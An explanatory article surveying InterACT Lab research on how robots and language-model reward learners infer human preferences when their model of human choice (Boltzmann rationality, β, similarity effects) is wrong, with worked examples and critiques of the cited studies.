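# InterACT Lab research on misspecified human models in reward inference

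## Why does a robot need a model of human choice, and what happens when the model is wrong?

Reward inference is the problem of working out what a person wants from what they do. Researchers represent those wants as a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes or actions by how much the person wants them. The symbol θ stands for the function's unknown numbers, the reward parameters. Engineers can try to write the reward function by hand, but they often get it wrong, so many researchers estimate it from behaviour instead. When the behaviour is a demonstration, such as a person driving a car, this is usually called inverse reinforcement learning.

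The InterACT Lab at the University of California, Berkeley, develops algorithms for interaction between people and machines. It has always worked on getting machines to do what people want. Its head, Anca Dragan, is on leave from Berkeley to lead AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, according to a biography on Underline, a site for conference talks.

### Reasoning backwards from a choice

In the talk *Optimized Misalignment*, Dragan described the basic difficulty: the robot has to act on a reward function that is in the person's head, and it never observes that function directly. It observes the person's behaviour instead. To treat behaviour as evidence, the robot needs a human model, which is an assumed rule for how likely each action is, given the person's reward function.

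An example in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) shows how a robot can draw different conclusions from the same behavior depending on how it models that rule. The robot has to find out whether walking on the grass is acceptable, and it sees a person keep to the pavement. If it assumes that people who are free to use the grass choose between grass and pavement at random, the probability that the grass is acceptable drops only from one half to one third. If it assumes that people know it is learning and always step on the grass when they may, as a signal, the same walk rules out that the grass is acceptable.

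The standard human model in this field is the Boltzmann model, also known as noisy rationality. People usually pick the better option, and they make mistakes more often when the options are close in value:

P(a | θ) = exp(β · V(a)) / Σ exp(β · V(b))

Here V(a) is the value of option a under the reward parameters θ, and the sum runs over every available option b. The rationality coefficient, β, sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the person approaches perfect rationality. If two options are worth 1 and 0, the person picks the better one 73% of the time at β = 1 and 99.3% of the time at β = 5. Only the gap in value matters, so options worth 101 and 100 give the same percentages.

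With two options, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one option depends on the difference between the two values. Developers use this model to train language models on human comparisons, in which a person marks the better of two answers. In the talk, Dragan treats Bradley–Terry and Boltzmann as names for the same model, and links today's reinforcement learning from human feedback to work that Dorsa Sadigh did with Dragan in 2015 and 2016, in which people compared two options. Dragan also said of the model, "This is completely wrong. It can be useful, but nonetheless, it's wrong."

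To get from a choice back to a reward function, the robot applies Bayes' rule:

P(θ | a) = P(a | θ) · P(θ) / Σ P(a | θ′) · P(θ′)

P(θ) is the prior, the robot's belief before it sees anything, and the result, P(θ | a), is the posterior. The sum runs over all the candidate reward functions θ′. Say there are two candidates. Under one, tea is worth 1 to the person and coffee 0, and under the other the values are swapped. The robot starts at 50% for each, and the person takes tea. If the robot assumes β = 1, its belief that the person prefers tea rises to 73%, and a second cup of tea brings it to 88%. If it assumes β = 5, a single cup brings it to 99.3%. A robot that starts 90% sure of coffee ends up 94% sure of tea after one cup if it assumes β = 5, but only 23% sure if it assumes β = 1.

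The coefficient therefore controls how much the robot infers from each choice, which is also why a robot can use it as a measure of trust in its own human model. With a wrong value, a single choice can mislead the robot. Suppose the person prefers coffee and has a true β of 1, while the robot assumes 5. The person will take tea 27% of the time, and the first time this happens, a robot that started at even odds becomes 99.3% sure of the wrong reward function. This mismatch between the assumed human model and the person's actual behavior is called misspecification. The example is about the mildest form of it, since the person is noisily rational, as the robot assumes, and only the value of β is wrong.

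### Biases as changes to one equation

People depart from the Boltzmann model in ways that no value of β can capture. They neglect the future, overestimate their chances of good outcomes, and fear losses more than they value gains. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) wanted to know how much such biases matter for reward inference, so they needed a common way to write them down.

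They started from the standard mathematics of acting over time. A state is a description of the situation at one moment, such as the position and speed of every car on a stretch of road. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after each action. The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for every step of delay: at γ = 0.99 a reward ten steps away keeps 90% of its value, and at γ = 0.5 it keeps about a tenth of one percent. A perfectly rational planner finds the value of each state by repeating a calculation called the Bellman update:

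V_new(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [ r(s, a, s′) + γ · V_old(s′) ]

For each action a in state s, the planner adds the immediate reward r to the discounted value of each possible next state s′. It then averages these sums, weighted by the probability of reaching each s′, to get the action's score. The value of s is the highest score. The planner repeats this for every state until the values stop changing. Choosing the best action in every state then gives the rational policy, where a policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state.

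Chan and colleagues then changed the equation one part at a time. Replacing the maximum with a softer average gives the Boltzmann person. Lowering γ gives a myopic person, who cares about little beyond the next few steps. Keeping γ as it is but running the update for only h rounds gives a second kind of myopic person, who sees nothing more than h steps ahead.

For the illusion of control, they raised each transition probability to a power n and rescaled the results to sum to one. If an action works 80% of the time, a person with n = 2 plans as if it worked 94% of the time. With a very large n, the person plans as if nothing could go wrong, while an n below 1 makes the world look more random than it is. Optimists inflate the probability of good outcomes, and pessimists inflate the probability of bad ones. Other versions changed the reward so that losses count more than gains, had the person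 seek the best single moment instead of the highest total, or used hyperbolic discounting, which is steep for the near future and shallow later on.

### What a wrong model costs

The first test used 20 randomly generated problems, each with 10 states and 2 actions. Three of the states carried rewards, each with four possible sizes, giving 64 candidate reward functions. A simulated person with a known reward function and a known bias acted for 3, 15 or 30 steps, and the robot computed the exact posterior. Chan and colleagues scored the robot by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the true reward function, so lower scores are better. A robot that assigns equal probability to all 64 candidates scores 4.16, and one that assigns the true function a probability of one in a thousand scores 6.9.

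When a simulated person had a systematic bias but the robot assumed the person was Boltzmann-rational with β = 10, the robot's inference could be so poor that it would have done better to ignore the person's behaviour and keep its prior. The loss from using the wrong model was also much larger than the differences in loss between biases when the robot used the right model. Chan and colleagues found the same harm in a simulated driving task.

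Their second environment, a 5-by-5 grid of slippery ice with holes and two rewards, shows how the inference goes wrong. The person walks to the reward at the bottom. A Boltzmann person would do that only if the bottom reward were not much smaller than the one at the top, so the robot concludes that the two are close in value or that the bottom one is better, and more walks of this kind would make it more certain. But the person is myopic, planning at most four steps ahead, and never took the top reward into account.

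A robot does not need a perfect human model to avoid most of this. In many cases, a robot that assumed the right type of bias did much better than one that assumed a Boltzmann person, even when it got the strength of the bias wrong. It could also do better when it confused the two kinds of myopia, assuming a short horizon when the person had a low discount factor, or the reverse. This is encouraging, though the tests used tiny worlds in which the robot could plan exactly. An earlier method by Rohin Shah, Dragan and others, which tried to learn people's biases with neural networks, did very little better than assuming a Boltzmann person. Shah's group attributed this to the networks being brittle compared with exact planning.

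### Why a biased person can reveal more

Chan and colleagues expected perfectly rational people to be the easiest to learn from. They turned out not to be. When the robot had the correct human model, every type of bias except loss aversion had at least one setting that led to better inference than perfect rationality, given enough data. With 30 steps of behaviour the best was a strong optimism, followed by the illusion of control at n = 0.1 and the Boltzmann model at β = 10. (An n of 0.1 makes outcomes look close to equally likely, so this simulated person underrates control, whatever the name of the bias.)

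The statistical comparison used the best setting of each bias, and many other settings made inference worse, especially extreme ones. So biases can help, but this result doesn't imply that a typical bias does.

In the driving task, a driver wants to merge into the right lane, between two slower cars, while keeping up speed. Each simulated driver had one of four levels of concern for speed. Those who planned seven steps ahead, the most far-sighted in the test, all merged in much the same way, so the robot could learn almost nothing about how much they cared about speed by watching them. Drivers who planned three or five steps ahead went off the road to overtake the front car if they cared enough about speed, and otherwise merged. A robot that knows the driver is short-sighted can tell from the overtaking that the driver cares a lot about speed.

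| Steps planned ahead | Log loss | Similarity of inferred to true reward | Return from acting on inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

An even guess among four candidates scores 1.386, so the robot learned almost nothing from the far-sighted driver, whose score is 1.383. The most short-sighted driver's score of 0.690 is about what the robot would get by narrowing four candidates down to two. The last two columns come from a separate method that produces a single best estimate. They somewhat overstate its accuracy, because Chan and colleagues started the search at the true reward to keep it from getting stuck. A perfect match would score 1 on similarity, and the best possible driving would score 1 on return. The gap in return is much smaller than the gap in similarity, so a badly wrong reward function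 can still produce passable driving in the situation where the robot learned it.

Chan and colleagues explained the pattern with mutual information, which measures how much knowing the person's policy reduces uncertainty about θ. Behaviour that is the same under every reward function has zero mutual information with θ, however sensible it is. They proved that the gap can be arbitrarily large, using a choice between an option worth θ, which is always positive, and an option worth nothing. A rational person takes the first option every time, whether θ is 1 or 100. A Boltzmann person with β = 1 takes it 73% of the time if θ is 1, 88% if θ is 2 and 95% if θ is 3, so the rate of mistakes reveals θ. The proof assumes that the robot knows those percentages exactly. A real robot would have to estimate them from repeated choices, and it would need many to distinguish 95% from 98%.

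If rational people all behave alike, a robot can copy them without knowing the reward, as long as nothing changes. But if the robot has a different body from the person, or has to act somewhere new, the best action may depend on the part of θ that the rational behaviour did not reveal. Chan and colleagues constructed a case in which it does.

### Why the people were simulated

All of these people were simulated, for two reasons. First, experimenters cannot choose which bias a volunteer will have, because real people have a mixture of biases, including some that psychologists have not yet described. Second, nobody can observe a real person's true reward function. Researchers could ask people what they want, but they would need a human model to interpret the answers, and they could not tell if that model were wrong.

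Paying people is a partial way round this. Milli and Dragan used data from an earlier experiment in which sixty online participants moved around a grid and earned two cents for each point, with points set by the experimenters. Some participants were also trying to teach a learner which tiles were safe. A robot that interpreted those demonstrations as teaching did worse than one that assumed people were only trying to earn points, even though the teaching model was state of the art and predicted their behaviour fairly well. So a human model that predicts people better does not always lead to better reward inference, and a good fit to real behaviour is not enough to show that a model is safe to use. Payment works only for wants that money can create, so it would not reveal how much someone minds a robot passing close by.

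Simulation avoids the problem by making the true reward known, but the results hold only for the simulated people. Each had one bias, of fixed strength, in a form that fits into the Bellman update. The experiments cannot show how large the losses would be with real people, or whether real biases match the helpful settings or the harmful ones. Chan and colleagues suggested that people might learn to act short-sightedly on purpose when demonstrating a task to a robot, to give it more information, and said that user studies were needed to find out how to use this.

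## Can a robot notice that its model of a person is failing?

Engineers usually choose β once and keep it fixed. This works badly when a human model fits someone well at first and then stops fitting, for example because she swerves around something the robot cannot see. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, proposed that the robot re-estimate β at every step and use it as a measure of confidence in its own model. A low β, usually interpreted as a sign that the person chooses badly, in their method means that the robot's model explains her movements badly, however sensible they are.

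The running example is a small quadcopter crossing a room where someone is walking. The robot assumes the person wants to reach a certain spot by the shortest route, so the value of a step is the negative of the sum of its length and the distance remaining afterwards. The Boltzmann model turns these values into probabilities.

### Updating β after each step

The robot keeps about ten possible values of β, spaced on a logarithmic scale, with a probability for each. After each step the person takes, the robot updates them with Bayes' rule, where ∝ stands for rescaling the results to sum to one:

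new belief in β ∝ P(step | β) · old belief in β

Suppose the robot considers only two values of β, 0.05 (low confidence) and 10 (high confidence), and starts at even odds. The person can take a direct step towards the goal (value 0) or a sidestep (value −1). A sidestep has a chance of about 1 in 22,000 at β = 10 and 49% at β = 0.05, so a single sidestep puts over 99.9% of the probability on low confidence. A direct step is almost certain at β = 10, but it also has a 51% chance at β = 0.05, so a single direct step raises the probability of high confidence only to about 66%.

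So the robot's confidence in its model falls quickly and recovers slowly. This is safer than the reverse, but the recovery can be too slow. After one sidestep, the robot in the illustration would need 14 direct steps to return to even odds. Because a model may fit at one moment and not the next, Fisac and colleagues let the belief drift back towards equal probabilities in the time between observations, which discounts older steps. If the robot moves its belief a tenth of the way back to even odds each time, it needs only four direct steps.

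### Predicting where the person will be

To predict where the person will go, the robot starts from their current position and assigns each possible next step its Boltzmann probability. It repeats this from every position the person might have reached, producing a probability map for each future moment. A high β concentrates the probability in a narrow band leading to the goal, while a low β spreads it in all directions. The robot combines the maps, weighting each by its belief in that β. A surprising step shifts this belief toward low β, which widens the forecast almost at once.

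If the robot is also unsure where the person is going, it keeps a probability for every pair of β and goal, and updates them all with the same rule. If the person walks straight to one of the known goals, pairs with that goal and a high β become more probable. If she heads somewhere that isn't on the list, no goal explains her steps well, and the probability moves to low values of β whatever the goal. When there are too many unknowns for this, the robot can keep a single running estimate of them and update probabilities only for β. The quadcopter handles walking speed this way.

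### The safety certificate

Planning has to be fast, so the planner uses a simplified model in which the quadcopter can change speed instantly. The real quadcopter has inertia and is pushed around by wind. An earlier method, *FaSTrack* (Herbert, Chen and colleagues, 2017), accounts for this difference by computing in advance a box around the planned position. The real vehicle will not leave that box, whatever path the planner picks, as long as disturbances such as wind stay within set limits. A longer version, *FaSTrack* (2021), leaves sensing errors for future work.

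For each point on a possible path, the quadcopter adds up the probability that the person will be somewhere they could collide with any part of the box. If the total is above 1%, it rejects the point.

Fisac and colleagues presented the resulting paths as collision-free with arbitrarily high probability, but the guarantee is weaker than that because the robot takes the highest risk at any single moment as the risk of the whole path. This is only a lower bound, and the true risk can be considerably higher. If a path has ten moments with a 0.9% risk each, it passes the 1% test, yet the chance of a collision somewhere along it would be 8.6% if the risks were independent. The robot doesn't calculate the true figure, which will usually be lower than 8.6% because a person who is in the way now will probably still be there a moment later.

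Fisac and colleagues acknowledged that the approximation is optimistic. They replied that the robot replans constantly, so it can abandon a path when the estimated risk rises. Replanning should help a lot in practice, but it doesn't bound the probability of a collision. It also depends on the robot having time to get away, and this quadcopter's planned speed is at most 0.25 metres per second in each direction, while the person nearby walks at about 1 metre per second. The journal version, *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance* (2020), makes the more careful claim that the paths are collision-free "to a good approximation".

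### Testing it on recorded walks

Fisac and colleagues used motion capture to record 48 walks by 16 people, then replayed them against a simulated quadcopter. They compared a robot that updated β with two robots whose β was fixed, one at 0.05 and the other at 10. In the first setting, people walked straight to a goal in the robot's model. In the second, they had to avoid a coffee spill that was missing from the model. In the third, they walked to two goals in the model and then back to the start, which the model did not include as a goal.

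| Setting | Closest distance to the person | Travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Complete model | Similar for all three robots | Similar for all three robots |
| Unseen spill | Larger with updated β than with either fixed value | Shorter with updated β than with either fixed value |
| Unknown goal | Similar for all three robots | Several seconds shorter with updated β |

The spill gives the best evidence for the method, since the robot that updated β was both safer and faster. In the first setting, where the model was right, updating did no harm. Fisac and colleagues had expected the low-confidence robot to waste time there by being too careful, but it didn't. They also flew a real quadcopter, a Crazyflie 2.0, around a person, though this was a demonstration and not a measured comparison.

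The two fixed values of β are extremes, so the test can't rule out that a robot with β fixed at 1, for example, would have done nearly as well as the one that updated it. The recorded walkers also could not react to the robot, which matches the method's assumption that people ignore it. Fisac and colleagues defended this assumption by arguing that a person who tries to avoid the robot will only make things safer. But people who meet in a corridor sometimes step to the same side, so trying to avoid a collision doesn't always reduce the risk.

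Another, more basic limit is that the robot can't tell from a low β what is wrong with its model, only that something is. A spill, an unknown destination and a phone call that makes someone pace about can all lower β.

### Traffic and crowded rooms

The idea also works with neural networks that predict traffic. In one scene from *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022), a car crosses an intersection at 21 metres per second while another driver pulls out too early. The network predicts that this driver will wait, because the cars nearby are all waiting. With a confidence estimate added, the first car detects a possible collision 47.8 metres from the stop line. Without one, it detects the danger only at 5.83 metres and crashes despite braking as hard as it can. This single scene doesn't show how often the method helps.

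Speed was another obstacle, since the full forecast has to cover every position the person might reach. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) replaces this calculation with 8,192 simulated walkers. Each gets a β and a goal drawn at random from the robot's current belief, then takes random steps according to the Boltzmann model. A graphics processor can move all the walkers at once, so forecasting one person's movements ten steps ahead takes 0.008 seconds.

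Lu and colleagues report that the method runs 300 times as fast on a graphics processor (GPU) as on an ordinary processor (CPU), but they compare it with uncompiled Python code, which took 2.493 seconds. Compiled code on the CPU took 0.229 seconds, so the GPU is about 29 times as fast as compiled CPU code.

They then tested a wheeled robot in a room with up to five people. At first it was too cautious because the forecasts filled most of the free space, so they restricted the movements it predicted for people standing still. They attributed some near-misses to tracking errors and mismatches between the model and real behaviour. People often changed course in response to the robot, contrary to the assumption that they ignore it.

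### When a push means something the robot doesn't know about

A failing model can do more lasting damage in reward inference than in prediction, because the robot may learn the wrong thing and keep acting on it. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) studied a robot arm that carries a cup while a person pushes it to correct its path. The robot scores paths by a few features, such as the cup's height above the table, weighted by θ. Suppose the person pushes the arm away from her body, but the robot has no feature for distance from people. If the push also lowers the cup, a robot using an ordinary learning method will infer that she wants the cup closer to the table.

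Bobu and colleagues detect this by asking how efficient the push was. If she had wanted to lower the cup, she would have pushed straight down. The robot works out the gentlest push, u*, that would have changed the known features by the same amount as the actual push, u. It then estimates:

β = k / (2 · (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here ‖u‖² measures the effort of the push, and k is the number of dimensions of the push, which is seven for this arm, one for each joint. If a push has an effort of 4, in arbitrary units, and the gentlest equivalent push has an effort of 3.9, β is 35, and the push makes sense as a correction to the height. If the gentlest equivalent has an effort of only 0.5, β is 1, and she probably wanted something else.

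The robot uses this β to estimate the probability that the correction concerns a feature it knows. It bases the estimate on examples where the experimenters had told people what to correct. The higher the probability, the more the robot changes θ. If the probability is zero, it leaves θ unchanged.

In a study with 12 people, this reduced the error in the arm's path when people corrected something outside the robot's model (p = 0.001). When they corrected something the model included, there was no significant difference from ordinary learning. Participants also reported less unintended learning. They did not find the robot significantly better at the task or at understanding what they wanted, which makes sense, because a robot that ignores a push doesn't learn what the push was for.

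A journal extension, *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), applied the idea to full demonstrations, with a joint belief over θ and β. Doubling every weight in θ and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so β can be interpreted only if the overall size of θ is fixed. The robot therefore considers only weightings of one overall size. The experiments used 19 such weightings, each with nine possible values of β.

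Twelve people moved the robot's arm by hand. When they tried to keep the cup away from a laptop, which was one of the robot's features, the robot was highly confident in the right answer in 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which was not one of its features, the robot spread its belief over all the weightings at the lowest values of β, as it should.

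Two other cases went less well. From a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, and the robot became confident that people cared about the laptop. In the other case, people tried to keep the cup close to the table, and the robot had a feature for that. But they lowered the cup gradually, while the best path by the robot's measure goes straight down and then along. A single demonstration could therefore look like a poor fit, though the robot found the right answer when it used all 12 together.

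This second failure is close to the central problem of reward inference. A low β may mean that the robot lacks the right feature, or that people don't choose in the way the Boltzmann model assumes, and Bobu and colleagues say that their method can't distinguish between the two. Giving the robot many more features and weightings doesn't help by itself, because a wrong candidate is then more likely to fit, and the robot needs more varied behaviour to notice that something is wrong.

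### Measuring β beforehand

A robot can also estimate β before it starts learning what someone wants. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023) gave people a known reward function, asked for feedback that fitted it, and chose the β that best explained that feedback. They estimated β separately for each type of feedback because comparing two paths is often easier than demonstrating a good one.

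They found that overestimating β is worse than underestimating it, so a low guess is safer when β is uncertain. If a person never makes mistakes, the true reward function is among the best explanations of their behaviour at any β. But if the person does make a mistake, it is strong evidence against that function when β is high. Under the true reward function, a choice one point of reward worse than the best one has a probability of at most 37% at β = 1, and at most 0.005% at β = 10.

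In simulations, fitting β also reduced the harm from the systematic biases of short-sightedness and paying attention only to the most intense moments, but not from optimism. The best β for an optimist varied more from one reward function to another, so a value fitted on one task was less useful on another. Even where fitting helped, a robot that modeled the actual bias often did much better.

The best kind of feedback to ask for also depends on β. Demonstrations were the most informative when simulated people were highly rational, and comparisons were the most informative when they were not. In a study with seven people, who had to give demonstrations with slippery controls, fitting β improved what the robot learned from demonstrations. It made little difference to what the robot learned from comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The gain from fitting β was especially large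 when the robot chose which kind of feedback to request. The sample was small, and the method requires people to act on a reward function they are given, which is not always practical.

### Adjusting β for biased answers

None of these methods reliably catches people who are consistently wrong. If most people fall for the same fallacy, their choices look orderly, and a reward function that favours the fallacy may explain them with a high β. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026), which studies language models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, therefore uses a second language model to estimate the probability that each choice reflects a cognitive bias. The higher that probability, the lower the β for that comparison. When β is near 0, the choice has almost no effect on the learned reward.

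The main test used questions designed to provoke 29 kinds of bias, with the biased answer labeled as better three times out of four. After training on these labels, the model answered correctly 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% for the same model without this training and about 1.7% for versions trained with a fixed β.

These are large gains, but Horter and colleagues simulated the biased labels, and real people's mistakes may be harder to detect. The gains also depended on how accurately the judge detected each bias. For the 21 biases it detected with more than 85% accuracy, the share of correct answers was over 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed β. For the four it detected with less than 55% accuracy, the gain was at most one point.

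## Does the standard model misjudge choices among similar options?

The Boltzmann model can also fail when people choose sensibly, because its predictions depend on how many options there are. Suppose someone can walk around an obstacle on the left or on the right, and both routes are equally good. The model gives each a probability of 50%. If there are two more routes on the right, almost the same as the first and just as good, the model gives each of the four 25%. The predicted chance of going left has halved, even though the left route is still as good as the others. In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) used this example to argue that robots need a different model.

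The Boltzmann model has this fault because it is a special case of a rule that the psychologist Duncan Luce published in 1959. Luce's rule gives each option a positive value, and the probability of choosing an option is its value divided by the sum of the values of all the available options. In the Boltzmann model, an option's value is the exponential of β times its reward. Under Luce's rule, the odds between two options never depend on what else is available.

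The economist Gerard Debreu pointed out the problem with this in 1960. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, use a modified version of his example, with a train and three buses of different colours. A traveller who doesn't care about colour picks the bus 60% of the time when choosing between the train and one bus. When all three buses are available, she should still take the train 40% of the time. But under Luce's rule, each bus has a weight of 3 to the train's 2, so the train's share drops to 2/11, or 18%. Economists call this the duplicates problem.

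This problem arises constantly in robotics. A robot arm can reach a cup by a continuum of paths. Most have many near-copies, but some have few, such as a path that squeezes between two obstacles or one that takes a joint close to its limit. Almost any real space of trajectories is uneven in this way, like the earlier example with one route on the left and three on the right.

### Dividing by similarity

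Gul and colleagues' solution, the attribute rule, treats each option as a bundle of attributes. The person first picks an attribute by Luce's rule, then picks among the options that have it:

P(o) = Σ over attributes x of o: [ w(x) / Σ w(x′) ] · [ s(x, o) / Σ s(x, o′) ]

Here w(x) is the value of attribute x, and s(x, o) is how strongly option o has it, usually 0 or 1. The sum in the first denominator runs over all the attributes on offer, and the sum in the second runs over all the options. Suppose a traveller is equally happy with two destinations and doesn't care about the airline. One airline flies to both, and a second flies only to the first. Half the time she picks the first destination and is equally likely to take either airline. The other half she picks the second destination, which only the first airline serves. The first airline therefore gets 25% + 50% = 75%. If a third airline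 starts flying to the second destination only, the first airline's share falls to 50%. Under Luce's rule it would fall to 60%.

Bobu and colleagues adapted this to trajectories in two steps. They first took a trajectory's attribute to be its whole list of features, φ(ξ), such as its length and its distance from an obstacle. Trajectories with exactly the same features then count as one option and share its probability. Exact matches are rare in a continuous space, so they replaced the yes-or-no match with a degree of similarity. The result is LESS, short for "Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections":

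p(ξ) ∝ exp(β · R(ξ)) / Σ s(ξ, ξ′)

s(ξ, ξ′) = exp(−‖φ(ξ) − φ(ξ′)‖² / 2σ²)

R(ξ) is the reward of trajectory ξ. The sum adds up the similarity of ξ to every trajectory, including itself, and becomes an integral in a continuous space. The similarity s is 1 when two trajectories have identical features and falls towards 0 as their features become more different.

In the opening example, the left route resembles only itself, so its sum is 1. If the three routes on the right are practically identical, each has a sum of 3. The weights are then 1 for the left route and 1/3 for each route on the right, which brings the probability of choosing the left route back to 50%. If the similarity between each pair of right-hand routes were 0.5, each would have a sum of 2, and the probability of choosing the left route would be 40%.

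The answer therefore depends on σ, which sets how close two trajectories must be to count as similar. LESS reduces to the Boltzmann model when σ is tiny, because every trajectory then resembles only itself, and when σ is huge, because all trajectories then resemble each other equally. In both cases the sum of similarities is the same for every trajectory and cancels out. Bobu and colleagues choose the σ that makes a sample of trajectories most probable under a density built from the same similarities. As printed, their formula includes each trajectory's similarity to itself, with a factor of 1/σ that grows without limit as σ shrinks, so maximizing it would always drive σ to zero. A working version has to leave that term out or score σ on new trajectories.

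### Do people choose this way?

Bobu and colleagues tested the model on people without knowing anyone's true reward function. They told participants to find a short path around an obstacle on a grid, but participants might also have liked going left for its own sake. The researchers therefore ran a control with one good route on each side and measured the ratio of left to right choices. From that ratio, both models predict how people will choose when two more good routes are added on the right, whatever the underlying rewards are.

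The researchers recruited 80 people online and excluded three who failed an attention check. Each person saw only one of the two sets of routes. In the control, 47.5% went left, compared with 41% when the extra routes were added. For the set with added routes, the Boltzmann model predicted 23%, and LESS, treating the three right-hand routes as full duplicates, predicted 47.5%.

A chi-square test on the 37 people who saw the added routes rejected the Boltzmann prediction (X² = 6.27, p < 0.05) but not the LESS prediction (X² = 0.72, p = 0.4). This is decent evidence against the Boltzmann model but little evidence for LESS, because with so few people the test would not have rejected any prediction between about 26% and 56%. Both predictions also rely on the control group's 47.5% being exact, though it came from only 40 people.

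Bobu and colleagues therefore added an equivalence test to check how far the true proportions could plausibly be from a prediction. The smallest bound they could establish was 0.22 for LESS and 0.39 for Boltzmann. These distances between pairs of probabilities correspond to about 16 and 28 percentage points in the share going left. LESS does better, but it may still be off by 16 points, so its accuracy remains fairly uncertain. People also preferred one of the right-hand routes to the other two, which neither model predicted. Over all four routes, the bounds were closer together, at 0.29 for LESS and 0.36 for Boltzmann.

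### What crowding does to reward inference

A model that predicts choices badly can also distort what the robot learns from them. Take the one route on the left and the three on the right again, and suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that the person prefers the left or the right, with the preferred side worth 1 and the other 0. At β = 1, its belief in the side she chose becomes:

| What the person does | Boltzmann | LESS |
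|---|---|---|
| Takes the left route | 81% | 73% |
| Takes one of the right routes | 63% | 73% |

Under the Boltzmann model, a person who prefers the right spreads her choices over three good routes, so seeing her take any one of them is weak evidence of that preference. There is only one left route, so seeing her take it is stronger evidence that she prefers the left. In general, if people choose as LESS describes, the Boltzmann model gives too little weight to demonstrations in crowded regions of feature space and too much to those in sparse ones.

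Bobu and colleagues tested this in a small grid world with two objects, where the robot had to learn whether to stay close to each object or keep away. They generated 1,200 sets of demonstrations from simulated people who followed LESS and another 1,200 from simulated people who followed the Boltzmann model, with 150 random seeds for each of eight reward functions. On average, the robot gave the true reward function a higher probability when its human model matched the simulated person (p < 0.001 for both kinds of simulated people). So LESS isn't better for every kind of person. The case for using it depends on real people behaving more like LESS than like the Boltzmann model, and the main evidence for that is the online study.

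Some individual cases also differ from the average. In one set of demonstrations from a LESS person, two paths passed near the bottom object and lay in a fairly crowded region, while the rest avoided both objects and lay in a sparse region. LESS gave weight to all the paths and did not settle on whether the person wanted to avoid both objects or only the top one. The Boltzmann model gave almost no weight to the two paths in the crowded region and confidently inferred that she wanted to avoid both objects, which happened to be right. If those two paths had been in the sparse region instead, the Boltzmann model would have been equally confident in a wrong answer.

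One weakness of LESS is that it needs the features people use to judge similarity. For example, someone who cares only about a route's length may still see all the routes to the right of an obstacle as alike. In another simulation, people judged similarity partly by a path's average position, which the robot couldn't observe, and LESS still gave better inference than Boltzmann (p < 0.001). Bobu and colleagues take this result "with a grain of salt" because a hidden feature could make every option look different to the person. She would then choose as the Boltzmann model predicts even though she followed LESS, and the Boltzmann model might do better. The robot can compare whole trajectories instead of features, but this assumes people judge similarity that way too.

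### Steadier, but not necessarily more accurate

On a real robot arm, the sum over all trajectories is too large to compute, so engineers use a sample. Different samples can be concentrated in different regions, which can change what the robot learns. To see how much this matters, Bobu and colleagues had 12 people guide a seven-jointed arm through three tasks with a mug: keeping it close to the table, away from a laptop and away from their own bodies. They ran the inference with samples of 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 trajectories, using ten different samples of each size, and measured how much the ten posteriors differed.

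When the robot learned from one demonstration at a time in the laptop task, LESS was steadier than the standard model with samples of 10, 30 and 100. With 300 or more, the two models did not differ significantly. The table task showed a similar trend, but in the task about the person's body the models differed only with samples of 1,000.

When the robot pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, LESS gave less consistent results than the Boltzmann model. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a pool of 12 probably includes a few demonstrations from sparse regions, and that these dominate the Boltzmann inference. If those few agree with each other, the Boltzmann model gives much the same answer each time.

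These results don't show which model was more accurate, since nobody knew the participants' true reward functions. Steadiness alone doesn't establish accuracy, because a robot that ignored every demonstration and kept its prior would also be perfectly steady. Bobu and colleagues leave open whether the Boltzmann model is preferable when there are many varied demonstrations.

### Near-duplicate answers in language-model training

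Language models can word the same answer in countless ways. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the number of versions in the training data often reflects how developers sampled the answers as much as what people prefer.

Most training data comes from comparisons of two answers, so a third answer can't draw choices away from either one. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) argued that the standard methods still assume Luce's independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), that human preferences over text violate it, and that the results become much worse when each question comes with four answers instead of two. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) proved in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that even with pairwise comparisons, adding a near-copy of one answer can substantially change the reward function that standard training learns.

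Adding near-copies of an answer can change the learned ranking, because the learned reward ranks answers by their average win rate against all the others in the data. Suppose people are comparing descriptions of Paris, and art beats romance 60% of the time, art beats food 60% of the time, and romance beats food 90% of the time. With one description of each kind, romance ranks first, averaging 65% to art's 60%. If we add two near-copies of the art description, and the three art descriptions split their comparisons with one another evenly, each averages 55% and ranks above romance, which averages 52.5%. This happens because people disagree. If they all shared one reward function and followed the Bradley–Terry model, enough comparisons would recover it however many copies there were.

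Procaccia and colleagues found such a reversal in an experiment where a language model wrote descriptions of Paris and simulated three types of annotator. Romance got the highest reward at first, but art did after they added near-copies. To fix this, they weight each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that lies closest to it, so near-copies split a weight between them. With these weights, adding near-copies barely changed the rewards. They caution that the experiment doesn't show how often duplicates cause problems in practice.

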